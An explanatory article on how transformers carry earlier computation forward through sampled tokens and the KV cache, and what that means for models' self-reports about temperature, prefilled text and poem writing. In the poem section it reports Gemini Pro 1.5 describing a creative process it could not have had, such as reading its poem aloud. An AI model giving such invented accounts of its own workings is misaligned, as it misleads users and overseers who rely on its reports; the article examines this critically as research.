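# How a transformer can access its own earlier computation: sampled tokens, cached activations and what they mean for self-reports

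## How earlier computation reaches later computation in a transformer

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, samples one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. Almost every large language model in use today is a transformer, a kind of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017 for machine translation.

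A user might ask a chatbot why it chose a certain word two paragraphs back, or whether it had settled on a number before writing one down. The model answers by running new computation at the end of the text, so it can report accurately on its earlier computation only if a causal path connects that computation to the new one. A transformer has two such paths. One is the text, since each token the model writes becomes part of its input. The other is the KV cache, a store of intermediate results from every earlier position, which the model reuses for each new token.

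The cache is easy to overlook because the visible part of generation is the loop of sampling a token and reading it back. Without the cache, every self-report about the past would have to be an inference from the model's own writing. Because later computation can also read cached activations, some self-reports might draw on an earlier internal state without going through the text, a possibility called direct access. The scope for direct access depends on how the architecture connects earlier computation to later computation.

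### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer is a stack of layers, and it runs the whole stack once at every position in the text. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta used here as the worked example, has 32 layers. At each position, the model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in this model) for the token there. Each layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. This running sum is called the residual stream of that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers. The residual stream does no processing of its own, and what one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it.

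Here $h_t^{\ell}$ denotes the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, $h_t^{0}$ is the token's starting vector, and $L$ is the number of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention followed by a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes the two parts in the same way.

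Attention works like a lookup. From the residual stream that enters layer $\ell$, the layer computes three vectors, using three matrices that stay fixed once training ends:

$$q_t^{\ell}=W_Q^{\ell}\,h_t^{\ell-1},\qquad k_t^{\ell}=W_K^{\ell}\,h_t^{\ell-1},\qquad v_t^{\ell}=W_V^{\ell}\,h_t^{\ell-1}$$

The query $q$ determines which earlier positions matter to position $t$. The key $k$ determines which later queries will match position $t$, and the value $v$ is the content that a matching position receives. The layer compares the query at $t$ with the key of every position $s$ up to and including $t$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

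$$a_{t,s}^{\ell}=\frac{\exp\left(q_t^{\ell}\cdot k_s^{\ell}/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp\left(q_t^{\ell}\cdot k_r^{\ell}/\sqrt{d}\right)},\qquad o_t^{\ell}=\sum_{s\le t}a_{t,s}^{\ell}\,v_s^{\ell}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key vector. Both sums stop at $t$, so nothing flows from later text to earlier text. Real models do this several times in parallel at each layer, in units called heads. The layer then adds the outcome to the residual stream, and the MLP adds its own contribution:

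$$\tilde h_t^{\ell}=h_t^{\ell-1}+W_O^{\ell}\,o_t^{\ell},\qquad h_t^{\ell}=\tilde h_t^{\ell}+\mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}\left(\tilde h_t^{\ell}\right)$$

(These formulas leave out normalisation and the encoding of word order, neither of which affects the argument.) After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, $z_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities:

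$$z=W_U\,h_t^{L},\qquad p(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

Whoever runs the model chooses the temperature, $\tau$. Low values concentrate the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and high values spread it out. A random draw from $p$ gives the next token. Both the division by $\tau$ and the draw come after the last layer.

Pakniyat (2026), which analyses language models using control theory, proves that appending a token leaves the residual streams at all earlier positions unchanged at every layer, because the attention sums for those positions never include the new token. The model can therefore compute each position's keys and values once and store them in the KV cache without ever revising them. To produce the next token, it needs only this cache and the newest token. Pakniyat shows that the result is mathematically identical to processing the whole text again, so anyone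 with the model and the text can rebuild the cache.

### The reach rule

The token route is influence that passes through a sampled token, which the model reads back in as input. The cache route is influence that passes through attention to the keys and values of earlier positions. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write the two as chains. In the notation above, for an earlier position $s$ and a later position $t$:

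$$\text{cache route: } h_s^{\ell}\rightarrow h_t^{\ell+1}\qquad\qquad \text{token route: } h_s^{L}\rightarrow p\rightarrow x_{s+1}\rightarrow h_{s+1}^{0}$$

where $x_{s+1}$ is the token drawn. The superscripts carry the important point. The cache route always leads upward in the stack, and only the token route leads back down to the bottom.

The queries, keys and values used to compute $h_t^{\ell}$, and the vector that the layer adds to, all come from residual streams after layer $\ell-1$, at position $t$ or earlier. A state $h_s^{\ell}$ can therefore first affect layer $\ell+1$, at its own position and at later ones, then layer $\ell+2$, and so on up. These steps never lead to layer $\ell$ or below at a later position. No layer follows the last layer, $L$, so no keys or values are computed from $h_s^{L}$. That state is used only to produce the logits, so it can affect later positions only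 through the sampled token.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, express the same rule as a set. When the model computes layer $\ell$ at position $t$, it can access earlier states only from positions $t'<t$ and layers $\ell'<\ell$. They describe a cached state as "depth-frozen", meaning that it persists but only the layers above the one that produced it can use it.

The following example uses a model with three layers and a text of three positions to show what each state at position 1 can affect through attention alone.

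| State at position 1 | Within reach at position 2 | Within reach at position 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1^0$, the token's starting vector | layers 1, 2 and 3 | layers 1, 2 and 3 |
| $h_1^1$, after layer 1 | layers 2 and 3 | layers 2 and 3 |
| $h_1^2$, after layer 2 | layer 3 | layer 3 |
| $h_1^3$, after layer 3 | nothing | nothing |

Suppose the model works something out in layer 2 at position 1. Layer 3 computes keys and values from the result, so positions 2 and 3 can use it in their own third layer, where it can still affect the choice of the next token. It cannot enter layer 1 or layer 2 at either position. If the same result had appeared one layer later, it would have affected only the choice of the second token. That token, however, enters position 2 as $h_2^0$, the input to layer 1, so all three layers can work on whatever information it expresses.

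The rule measurably limits what transformers can do. In *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) gave transformers programs of 100 statements that set, raised and lowered a few variables, sometimes conditionally, and asked for the values to print. Each update depends on the previous value, so the new value can appear only at least one layer above the old one, and the number of layers limits how many successive updates the model can compute. With three variables, four-layer transformers reached 33.7% accuracy, and eight-layer ones only 47.4%. Tirosh and colleagues cite a related 2024 result by Biran and others on questions that need two lookups in sequence. Models sometimes found the first answer in too late a layer to use it for the second, and when researchers copied that late state back into an earlier layer, they corrected up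 to 66% of such failures. An ordinary transformer can get the same benefit only by writing the intermediate result down as text. Some newer designs get it by changing the architecture to feed hidden states back in.

### Up within a position, across as keys and values

Each position in a transformer has its own residual stream, so calling the stream the model's memory can be misleading. The stream runs through the layers at that position and ends at the logits, and the next position starts a new one from its own token. The keys and values that each layer computes from the stream carry information from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues describe attention heads as moving information from one token's residual stream to another's. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) point out that the keys and values are the only components of a layer that depend on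 earlier tokens.

*Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), a paper on models with a limited attention window, draws the whole computation as a grid, with position running to the right and depth running upward. Information in such a picture moves up and to the right, and it can usually do so in many different orders. Count a path as a sequence of unit steps, each of them either one position to the right along the keys and values of a layer or one layer up. Crossing $m$ positions and $n$ layers takes $m+n$ steps, of which any $n$ can be the upward ones, so the number of paths is

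$$C(m+n,\,n)=\frac{(m+n)!}{m!\,n!}$$

For $m=2$ and $n=1$ this gives three. Start from the first-layer keys and values at position 1 and finish at the second layer's attention at position 3. The information can rise to layer 2 at position 1 and cross both positions there. It can cross to position 2 in layer 1, rise, and cross again in layer 2. Or it can cross all the way to position 3 in layer 1 and rise at the end. (Two steps to the right within one layer amount to a single attention lookup, because attention can skip over positions.)

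The number of paths grows quickly, reaching about $10^{30}$ across 100 positions and the 31 upward steps from the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B to its last. These paths all run through the same few thousand vectors, so they are not separate channels. But with so many of them, a later state seldom depends on an earlier one in just one way. Attention can read the original state, or a version that some position in between has already combined with other information.

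### How much each route can carry

A token is chosen from a vocabulary of $|V|$ entries, so it conveys at most $\log_2|V|$ bits. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which makes the maximum just under 17 bits. A token conveys much less when it is easy to predict, as it often is. Sampling also discards whatever the model had computed about the alternatives. For example, if two tokens had probabilities of 51% and 49%, the input at the next position contains only the one that was sampled.

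For the cache, the relevant number is how many values the model stores per position. Each layer stores one key and one value vector for each key/value head, so the total is

$$2\times\text{layers}\times\text{key/value heads}\times\text{head dimension}$$

Meta's paper lists 32 layers and 8 key/value heads for the 8B model. *RefineKV* (2026), a paper on compressing the cache, reports the same figures for Llama 3.1 8B specifically and gives a head dimension of 128. The cache therefore holds $2\times32\times8\times128=65{,}536$ numbers for every position in the text. At the usual 16 bits per number, that is 1,048,576 bits, about sixty thousand times the capacity of the token.

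Cache sizes differ in other models because designers have worked to shrink the cache. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) uses the same formula, in bytes, to compare three older models. *Minima-KV* (2026) applies it to a recent model in which only every fourth layer keeps full keys and values. The other layers keep a running state of fixed size for the whole text, so part of the model's memory of the past has no separate entry for each position.

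| Model | Layers with full keys and values | Key/value heads | Head dimension | Numbers stored per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 32 of 32 | 32 | 128 | 262,144 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 of 32 | 8 | 128 | 65,536 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 of 28 | 4 | 128 | 28,672 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 64 | 4 | 256 | 32,768 |

The cached keys and values are not a full record of the earlier computation. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer reduces a token's residual stream of 4,096 numbers to 1,024 numbers for the keys and 1,024 for the values. Other positions receive content only from the values, which are a quarter the size of the residual stream.

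### Capacity is not information used

Several measurements suggest that much of the cache's storage is unnecessary. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) reports that rounding the cache of Llama 3 70B from 16 bits per number to 8 doesn't reduce quality, and that careful rounding to 4 bits barely reduces it. So at least half the bits, and perhaps three quarters, can be removed with no detectable effect on standard tests.

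*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) tests how much text can be packed into a vector. A vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits could in theory encode about 1,931 tokens. When the researchers optimised input vectors to hold as much text as possible, the small model Llama 3.2 1B could recover 7,168 tokens from 16 of them, or 448 tokens per vector. That is a large amount, though under a quarter of the theoretical figure. But those vectors were optimised only for this task, and nothing in ordinary text processing pushes a model to pack its states so densely.

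Experiments that damage the cache bear more directly on self-reports. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz took four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters and replaced the states of all earlier tokens, at a chosen layer, with random vectors of the same length. On questions about capital cities, three of the models answered as well as before when the replacement was made in roughly the top 30% of layers, but replacement at lower layers could reduce their accuracy to chance. They also replaced the state of "Italy" with that of "France" in a question about Italy's capital. The models answered "Paris" when the swap was made below a certain layer, but still answered "Rome" when it was made in the top third.

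The tolerance depended on the task. The experimenters tested simple arithmetic only on the maths-trained Llemma 7B, because the other three models did very badly at it. Llemma tolerated random vectors only in the top 10% of layers, and disabling attention in the upper layers reduced its accuracy to chance. Random replacement at any depth left Mistral 7B's reading-comprehension score below its normal level. So models can recall a capital without the upper part of the cache, but they need it more for tasks that depend on every token.

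Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a similar pattern in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at all positions up to some point in a text and measured how much the computation changed at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network barely changed the later computation, apart from a few layers at the very top. The reach rule alone predicts some decline, since a state high in the stack has few layers above it that can use it, but the measured decline was much sharper, with a clear change near the middle of the network.

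Csordás and colleagues also applied the model's final readout to intermediate residual streams, a technique called the logit lens. The resulting predictions begin to resemble the final one at about the same depth where the influence on later positions fades. This weakens the case for direct access, because later positions seem to make little use of the keys and values computed from the states that best reveal the model's next word. But the evidence comes from ten grade-school maths problems, and solving a sum doesn't require information about which words the model favoured earlier. Answering a question about those preferences might use parts of the cache that arithmetic doesn't.

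### Prompt processing and prefilled replies

The word "prefill" has two meanings in this literature. Engineers use it for prompt processing, in which the model computes the keys and values for every position of an existing text in one parallel pass. *InfoFlow KV* (Teng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the normal sequence as one such pass over the prompt, followed by decoding, in which each new token adds its own keys and values to the cache. The prompt can be processed in parallel because no position has to wait for a token to be sampled.

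A prefilled reply is text that another party puts in the model's turn, as if the model had written it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) uses such replies to test whether a model can tell its own words from planted ones. The model usually takes in a prefilled reply by prompt processing, which is a way of computing, but the reply counts as prefilled because another party chose the words.

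Keys and values depend on the tokens, not on where they came from. If someone prefills exactly the words that the model would have sampled, the cache is the same as if the model had written them (up to tiny rounding differences), so nothing in it shows that the words came from elsewhere. If a prefilled word is unlikely, the model's states at the position just before it point toward some other word. Those states leave keys and values that later positions can compare with the prefilled word. By the reach rule, this comparison can't use the final probabilities, because they depend on the state after the last layer. It can use only what the lower layers had already computed about the next word.

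### Concept injection

The text normally determines the cache, so separating the two routes requires changing one without the other. Concept injection does this by adding a vector that represents a known concept to the model's residual stream. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, obtains such vectors by recording the model's activations just before it replies to a request like "Tell me about bread" and subtracting their average over many other words. The experimenter adds the vector at a chosen layer, strength and span of positions, then asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings, with no false alarms in 100 trials without injection. Weak injections tend to go unnoticed, and very strong ones make the output incoherent.

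The technique helps test for what Lindsey calls internality, the condition that a state must influence the report without passing through the model's sampled outputs. A detection therefore counts only if the model reports an injected thought before it has written the word for it. This rules out the token route as the source of the detection but does not establish that the cache route was responsible. In the basic experiment, the injection continues throughout the reply, so the vector is also present in the residual stream at the position that produces the answer. To isolate the cache route, the experimenter has to stop injecting before the model answers, so that the only trace of the concept is in the keys and values of earlier positions.

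## Guessing its own sampling temperature: a fact that only the text reveals

The KV cache holds no direct trace of the sampling temperature, because temperature takes effect only after the last layer. Unless the prompt states the temperature, a model can infer it only from the tokens already sampled. A correct guess is therefore an output-mediated report, meaning a self-report linked to the reported state through text the model has already produced. Researchers disagree about whether such a guess counts as introspection.

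### What temperature changes

With the logits divided by the temperature $\tau$, the odds between any two tokens $i$ and $j$ are

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j}=\exp\left(\frac{z_i-z_j}{\tau}\right)$$

so a temperature below 1 widens the gaps between tokens and a temperature above 1 narrows them. The ranking of the tokens stays the same. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At $\tau=0.5$ the scaled logits are 4, 2 and 0, their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and dividing by the total of 63.0 gives the probabilities. At $\tau=1.5$ the exponentials are 3.79, 1.95 and 1, with a total of 6.74.

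| Token | Logit | Probability at τ = 0.5 | at τ = 1 | at τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| B | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 28.9% |
| C | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 14.8% |

Suppose two copies of a model process the same prompt, one at temperature 0.5 and the other at 1.5. Until the first token is sampled, every residual stream, key and value is the same in both. They stay the same as long as both copies sample the same tokens. The cache depends only on the text, so once the text is known, the cache adds no evidence about the temperature.

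The sampled tokens are evidence of the temperature because token C is about nine times as likely at the high setting as at the low one, while token A is about one and a half times as likely at the low setting. Ten draws at the high setting, from predictions like these, would typically favour "high" over "low" by about 30 to 1. Some text is much less informative. If all the logits are equal, temperature changes nothing, and if one token's logit is far above the rest, the model writes that token at either setting.

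### The elephant sentences

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, tested this on Gemini Pro 1.0, a Google model whose temperature can range from 0 to 2, using 0.5 as the low setting and 1.5 as the high one. When asked only to estimate its temperature, the model usually denied having one, and sometimes misinterpreted the question as being about body temperature. They then told it that it was a language model with a temperature parameter. At the low setting it answered "relatively low", citing its recent responses, although the printed exchange contains no earlier ones. At the high setting it rambled and gave no estimate.

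The prompt that worked gave the model evidence to judge. It asked for a short sentence about elephants, then a paragraph on whether that sentence suggested a high or low temperature, and finally the single word HIGH or LOW. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", called the sentence simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", remarked on the unconventional imagery, and answered HIGH.

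Comșa and Shanahan present these examples as illustrations and say that they did not set out to measure accuracy. Their appendix includes ten more replies at the high setting, two of them wrong ones that they chose to show. In one, the model wrote "All montane african elephants prefer the grassland ecobiome" and answered LOW because the sentence was short and simple. In the other, the paragraph of reflection became incoherent and the answer was still LOW. The incoherence was strong evidence of a high temperature, since the model samples its reflection at the same setting as the sentence. In these replies, the model mostly reasons about how imaginative the elephant sentence is, which is only loosely related to the sampling temperature.

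### The lightweight definition

Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model, and if a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They call this definition lightweight because it drops two features that many philosophers have built into introspection: immediacy, the idea that the mind is present to itself without an intermediary, and privileged access, the idea that a person knows their own mind in a way nobody else can. Some accounts of human self-knowledge also drop these features, and hold that people work out their own states much as they work out other people's, by applying a theory of mind to their own behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan take no position on whether those accounts are right.

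The temperature reports fit this definition well. Whoever calls the model sets the temperature for that call, so training data alone cannot supply the answer. Humans have no sampling temperature, so the model can't be copying what people write about their own. Every step of the causal chain is also visible, from the temperature to the style of the sentence, to the model's reasoning about that style, to its verdict. Comșa and Shanahan add that the same steps could happen in the hidden reasoning that some newer models produce before they reply. The verdict would then look to a user like the result of looking inward.

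They also raise a difficulty for their own view. A model given another model's conversation can continue it as if the earlier text were its own, and would judge the temperature of that text in the same way. They respond by asking for the sentence and the temperature estimate in a single reply, which they treat as one operation by one entity. This makes it clearer whose report it is, but the report is still based on text that anyone can read.

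The phrase "a causal process" is also too broad. Suppose a model has to answer HIGH or LOW before writing anything else, and that the logit for LOW is one point above the logit for HIGH. The model has no evidence about its temperature. But it will answer HIGH 12% of the time at $\tau=0.5$ and 34% of the time at $\tau=1.5$, merely because a higher temperature evens out the odds. If the two settings are equally common, it will be right 61% of the time. (With the preference reversed, the same effect would reduce accuracy to 39%.) The higher temperature has caused the extra HIGH answers, and some of them are accurate, but the model has not detected its temperature. Derek Shiller, a philosophy researcher at Rethink Priorities, makes the general point in *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* (2026) that the definition is plausible only if someone specifies which causal processes qualify. Comșa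 and Shanahan's own example, in which the model reasons explicitly about evidence, is a much better candidate than this one.

### Privileged access

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that even the explicit reasoning isn't enough for introspection. They compare it to a case where an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them, and shows them the thermometer. The person can then correctly report a fever, and a causal process connects the fever to the report, but few people would call this introspection.

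Under their own definition, a process counts as introspection if it gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process need not be perfect. Reading an elephant sentence and judging how wild it is fails this test, because another reader can do the same. Hidden reasoning makes no difference, since an outsider could prompt the model for a sentence and judge that instead.

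The argument for the stricter definition is mainly practical. Self-reports would be valuable for checking whether a model is honest or well calibrated if they provided information that an outside evaluator couldn't get as easily. A model that only evaluates its own text is one more evaluator. Comșa and Shanahan could reply that the thermometer is an outside instrument, whereas a model's text is part of the process by which it works. That is a fair answer to the analogy, but it doesn't address the practical argument. The two definitions describe different properties, since a temperature report can have the causal link without giving the model any advantage over other readers.

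Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, objects on other grounds to a closely related lightweight account, which requires only that a system represent its own mental states and be able to use those representations in deciding what to do. In her view, this leaves out what is essential to genuine introspection.

### Asking for a crazy sentence

If a model estimates its temperature from how imaginative its sentence is, asking for an imaginative sentence should change the estimate. Song and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose these models because the Gemini models from the original work were no longer available. They asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence, or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0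 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for a total of 567 replies per model.

All four models nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one. The subject mattered less, though three of the four answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. So the answers depended largely on the adjective in the prompt and little on the actual temperature.

Song and colleagues then tested directly for privileged access. They took the sentences sampled at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and compared three ways of guessing which range each sentence came from.

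| Condition | Which model judges | What it judges from |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | the model that wrote the sentence | its own reply, as it writes it |
| Within-model prediction | the same model, in a new conversation | the sentence and a description of the prompt |
| Across-model prediction | a different model | the sentence and a description of the prompt |

A model with privileged access should do best in self-reflection. But accuracy there was no higher than in across-model prediction, and neither was better than random guessing. The adjective effect would produce chance-level accuracy, because each kind of prompt contributed the same number of sentences from each of the two temperature ranges. A model that always answers HIGH for crazy sentences and LOW for factual ones would therefore be right half the time.

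The result supports the stricter definition, and it also counts against the lightweight reading, because a report that is right only by chance isn't accurate. But the text may have given the models little evidence of the temperature. Comșa and Shanahan chose Gemini Pro 1.0 over Gemini Pro 1.5 because its outputs varied more with temperature, and if the four later models also write similar sentences at 0.5 and 1.5, no reader could tell the settings apart. The comparison between conditions is also weaker than it looks, because when every method scores at chance, the scores can't show whether one of them uses better information. In self-reflection, the model also sampled its verdict at the temperature under test, as high as 2, while the models in the prediction conditions gave theirs at temperature 0. The extra randomness could have hidden a small advantage for self-reflection.

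The same kind of comparison has favoured self-prediction in other tasks. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each did better than a second model, even one trained on the first model's behaviour. *Me, Myself, and $\pi$* (2026) also reports that frontier models predict their own behaviour better than peer models do. These results are compatible with the findings on temperature. A model's answers depend on its weights (the fixed numbers it acquired in training), and it uses the same weights to predict those answers. The sampling temperature is not in the weights, so a model's failure to report it is poor evidence about whether the model can report other internal facts.

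### Comparing the text with the cached prediction

Unlike the readers in these experiments, the model has a partial record of its own predictions. Just before it wrote each token, its activations encoded which tokens were likely, and part of that information remains in the cache. The model could compare each sampled token with the earlier prediction to measure how unlikely the token was. Shiller says temperature recognition would have to work this way if it involved anything like introspection. A model that keeps finding low-probability tokens in its own text could infer that its temperature is high.

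The usual measure of surprise is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave the token at $\tau=1$. In the three-token example this is 0.59 bits for A, 2.03 for B and 3.47 for C. The average over many draws then depends on the temperature:

$$\text{average surprise}=\begin{cases}0.80\text{ bits} & \tau=0.5\\ 1.20\text{ bits} & \tau=1\\ 1.43\text{ bits} & \tau=1.5\end{cases}$$

The middle figure follows from the model's own predictions, so an average below it indicates a temperature under 1, and one above it a temperature over 1. Someone with only the text cannot calculate that figure, because they don't know what else the model might have written.

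This method would use both routes, since the sampled token provides the evidence about temperature and the cache supplies the prediction needed to interpret it. It would work best where judging by style fails. At temperature 0, a model always takes its top-scoring token, even when the resulting sentence is wild. A reader judging that sentence by its style would guess HIGH, but a model that checked its cached predictions would find that every token matched its top prediction.

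Song and colleagues included temperature 0, and their models still answered HIGH to nearly all the crazy prompts. The models seem to have made little use of whatever the cache contained when giving those reports. Shiller notes that crazy sentences are an especially hard test, because so many continuations are possible that no token may stand out as likely. In that case the logits are nearly equal, and a rough copy of the prediction would not show which token had been slightly more likely. This could explain failures on crazy sentences, but not why the models tended to answer LOW after factual ones.

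In the within-model condition, the same model reads the same sentence, but the description of the prompt comes after it. The states it computes over the sentence therefore cannot reflect the request for something crazy or factual, and its predictions differ from those it made while writing. Only the self-reflecting model had the original predictions in its cache, and it gained no measurable benefit from them, though the same doubts about scores at chance apply.

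Whether a working surprise measure would count as privileged access depends on who the third party is. Someone with only the text could not match it, but someone who also had the model and the full prompt could run the text through the model once and read off the exact final probabilities. The model's own later positions never receive those probabilities. Song and colleagues exclude third parties with special knowledge of the situation, but don't say whether having a copy of the model counts as special knowledge.

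### The layer-timing objection

Shiller doubts that models measure surprise in this way, because of how attention connects the layers. By the reach rule, later positions can read only the states that led up to the final probabilities. Those states are closer to the final prediction in later layers, but the model also estimates the temperature layer by layer. Its early layers can read only early states from past positions, where the prediction is still rough, while its late layers can read a sharper prediction but have little computation left to use it.

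Counting layers shows how few the model has for this. Suppose that in a 32-layer model the prediction for the next token becomes readable after layer 24. At the next position, layer 25 can compare it with the actual token. Layer 26, at the position where the model answers, can then average the results over the whole sentence, since attention computes weighted averages. Six layers remain for turning the average into the word HIGH or LOW. If the prediction became readable only after layer 30, layer 31 would have to do the comparison and layer 32 the averaging, leaving only the last MLP to interpret the result. The measurements by Csordás, Manning and Potts on Llama 3.1 70B point toward this harder case, because the layers where predictions begin to resemble the final one had little influence on later positions.

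The objection makes a precise estimate of temperature unlikely, but a rough one might still be possible. To tell 0.5 from 1.5, a model only needs to notice whether unlikely tokens keep appearing. In the example, token C is nine times as common at 1.5. To tell 0.9 from 1.1, the model would have to distinguish token C appearing in 7.5% of draws from it appearing in 10.4%, which would require a much more accurate copy of the probabilities and a longer text.

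A model can also get around the shortage of layers by writing. With Comșa and Shanahan's prompt, the model writes a paragraph of reflection before giving its verdict. If a faint signal of surprise in the upper layers led it to write "unexpected", that word would enter the first layer at the next position, and every layer could then process it. The verdict would again be based on text the model had written, although cached activations had helped to choose the word.

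Shiller sees no reason to think that models introspect when they judge their temperature, and considers the task an unpromising test of introspection. The experiments so far support that judgement. Even if a model did measure how surprising its sampled tokens were, its temperature report would fail Lindsey's internality criterion, because temperature affects later computation only through those tokens. The model's prediction for each token, however, was in the cache before that token was sampled. Asking a model what it had been about to write, as in experiments with prefilled replies, is therefore a better test of the cache route than asking about temperature.

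## Explaining a poem or a sum after writing it

When someone asks a model how it wrote a poem, the poem is part of the input, and the model's training data contains many accounts of how people write poems. The model can give a convincing answer from these alone. An answer that described the model's own process would need some link to the computation that produced the poem, which happened before the question was asked.

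Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model wrote six lines in rhyming couplets and then described six steps, starting with brainstorming and ending with revision. According to its description of the revision step, it had "read the poem aloud several times" and adjusted the wording until it felt right. The model couldn't read anything aloud. It also didn't reason at length before replying, so there was no hidden draft to revise.

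Other parts of the account are harder to dismiss. Comșa and Shanahan allow that "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" might loosely describe activations that represent elephants. The model's claim that it chose a rhyme scheme might describe how the rhyme in the first two lines led it to rhyme the later ones. But they think the model was most probably imitating human self-reports, and they don't count the account as introspection.

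### The view that only the words remain

A more general argument would rule out introspection here, whatever the model said. According to this argument, a transformer computes many internal states to choose a token, but once it has sampled the token, those states are gone and the next step starts again from the text. When someone later asks about the poem, the states that produced it can affect the answer only through the words. The model would therefore be no better placed than any other reader to say how the poem came about.

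One objection to this token-only view is that the model processes the poem's words again when it replies, and so arrives at the same states as before. A defender of the view can reply that the second set of states comes from reading the poem and is connected to the first only through the text, so it isn't a trace of the first even if the two match.

Chalmers (2023) describes language models in similar terms. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* considers the objection that transformers are almost entirely feedforward, with no internal feedback loops, and that such systems lack memory-like states that persist over time. Chalmers replies that current models have a limited form of recurrence from the "recirculation of past outputs" and a limited form of memory from the recirculation of past inputs, both of which are text. He is writing about consciousness and makes no claim about how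 models explain their poems, but a reader who pictured a model's memory this way would naturally reach the token-only view.

The token-only argument fails for a transformer that keeps a KV cache. The keys and values computed while the model wrote the poem are still in memory, and the model attends to them as it answers the question. One critic used the argument against Comșa and Shanahan's poem example but later retracted it as false of modern transformers with a cache. The retraction came after a reader commented that human mental states are also gone by the time people report them, and that what matters is whether those states left effects that the report depends on. Memory preserves such effects in people, and cached activations could preserve them in a transformer.

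The argument still holds for the state after the last layer, which can affect later positions only through the sampled token.

### What the architecture permits

Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, made the opposing case in a 2025 post on X, *How information flows through transformers*. Janus argues that so many paths lead from earlier activations to later computation that it is wrong to claim language models cannot, even in principle, introspect on their earlier states. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues summarise this argument in *Latent Introspection* (2026), in a document they gave to a model in one experiment.

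Janus also argues that the value vectors are large enough to pass on nearly all the information in a residual stream. This overestimates the capacity of models like Llama 3.1 8B, whose value vectors are much smaller than the residual stream. But the main argument doesn't require a complete record, because a small part of an earlier state could be enough for a useful report.

The conclusion is only about what is possible. Janus treats how models use this freedom in practice as a separate question. Answering it requires evidence about what a particular model computed, how it used the result, and what it later said about the computation.

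### How Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) provides some of this evidence for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs with 30 million features. A feature is a unit that is inactive most of the time and often represents something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced one another and the next token. The resulting diagram describes the imitation, so they checked it by changing the same features inside the original model. They obtained a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are from these successes.

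In one case, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline, before the second line began. They had expected the model to choose a rhyming word only at the end of the line. The sound of "it" had activated features for the rhyme, and these had activated the features for the two candidate words.

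The researchers then suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green", which they had found in another poem. They did this at one position at a time and measured the probability of different final words. The change had an effect only at the newline.

That result shows that the model uses cached activations to carry a plan from one position to another. In this experiment, the other words of the second line stayed in place, and the newline token is the same whichever word the model has planned, so the text gave no sign of the change. The change could reach the end of the line only through the keys and values of the newline position.

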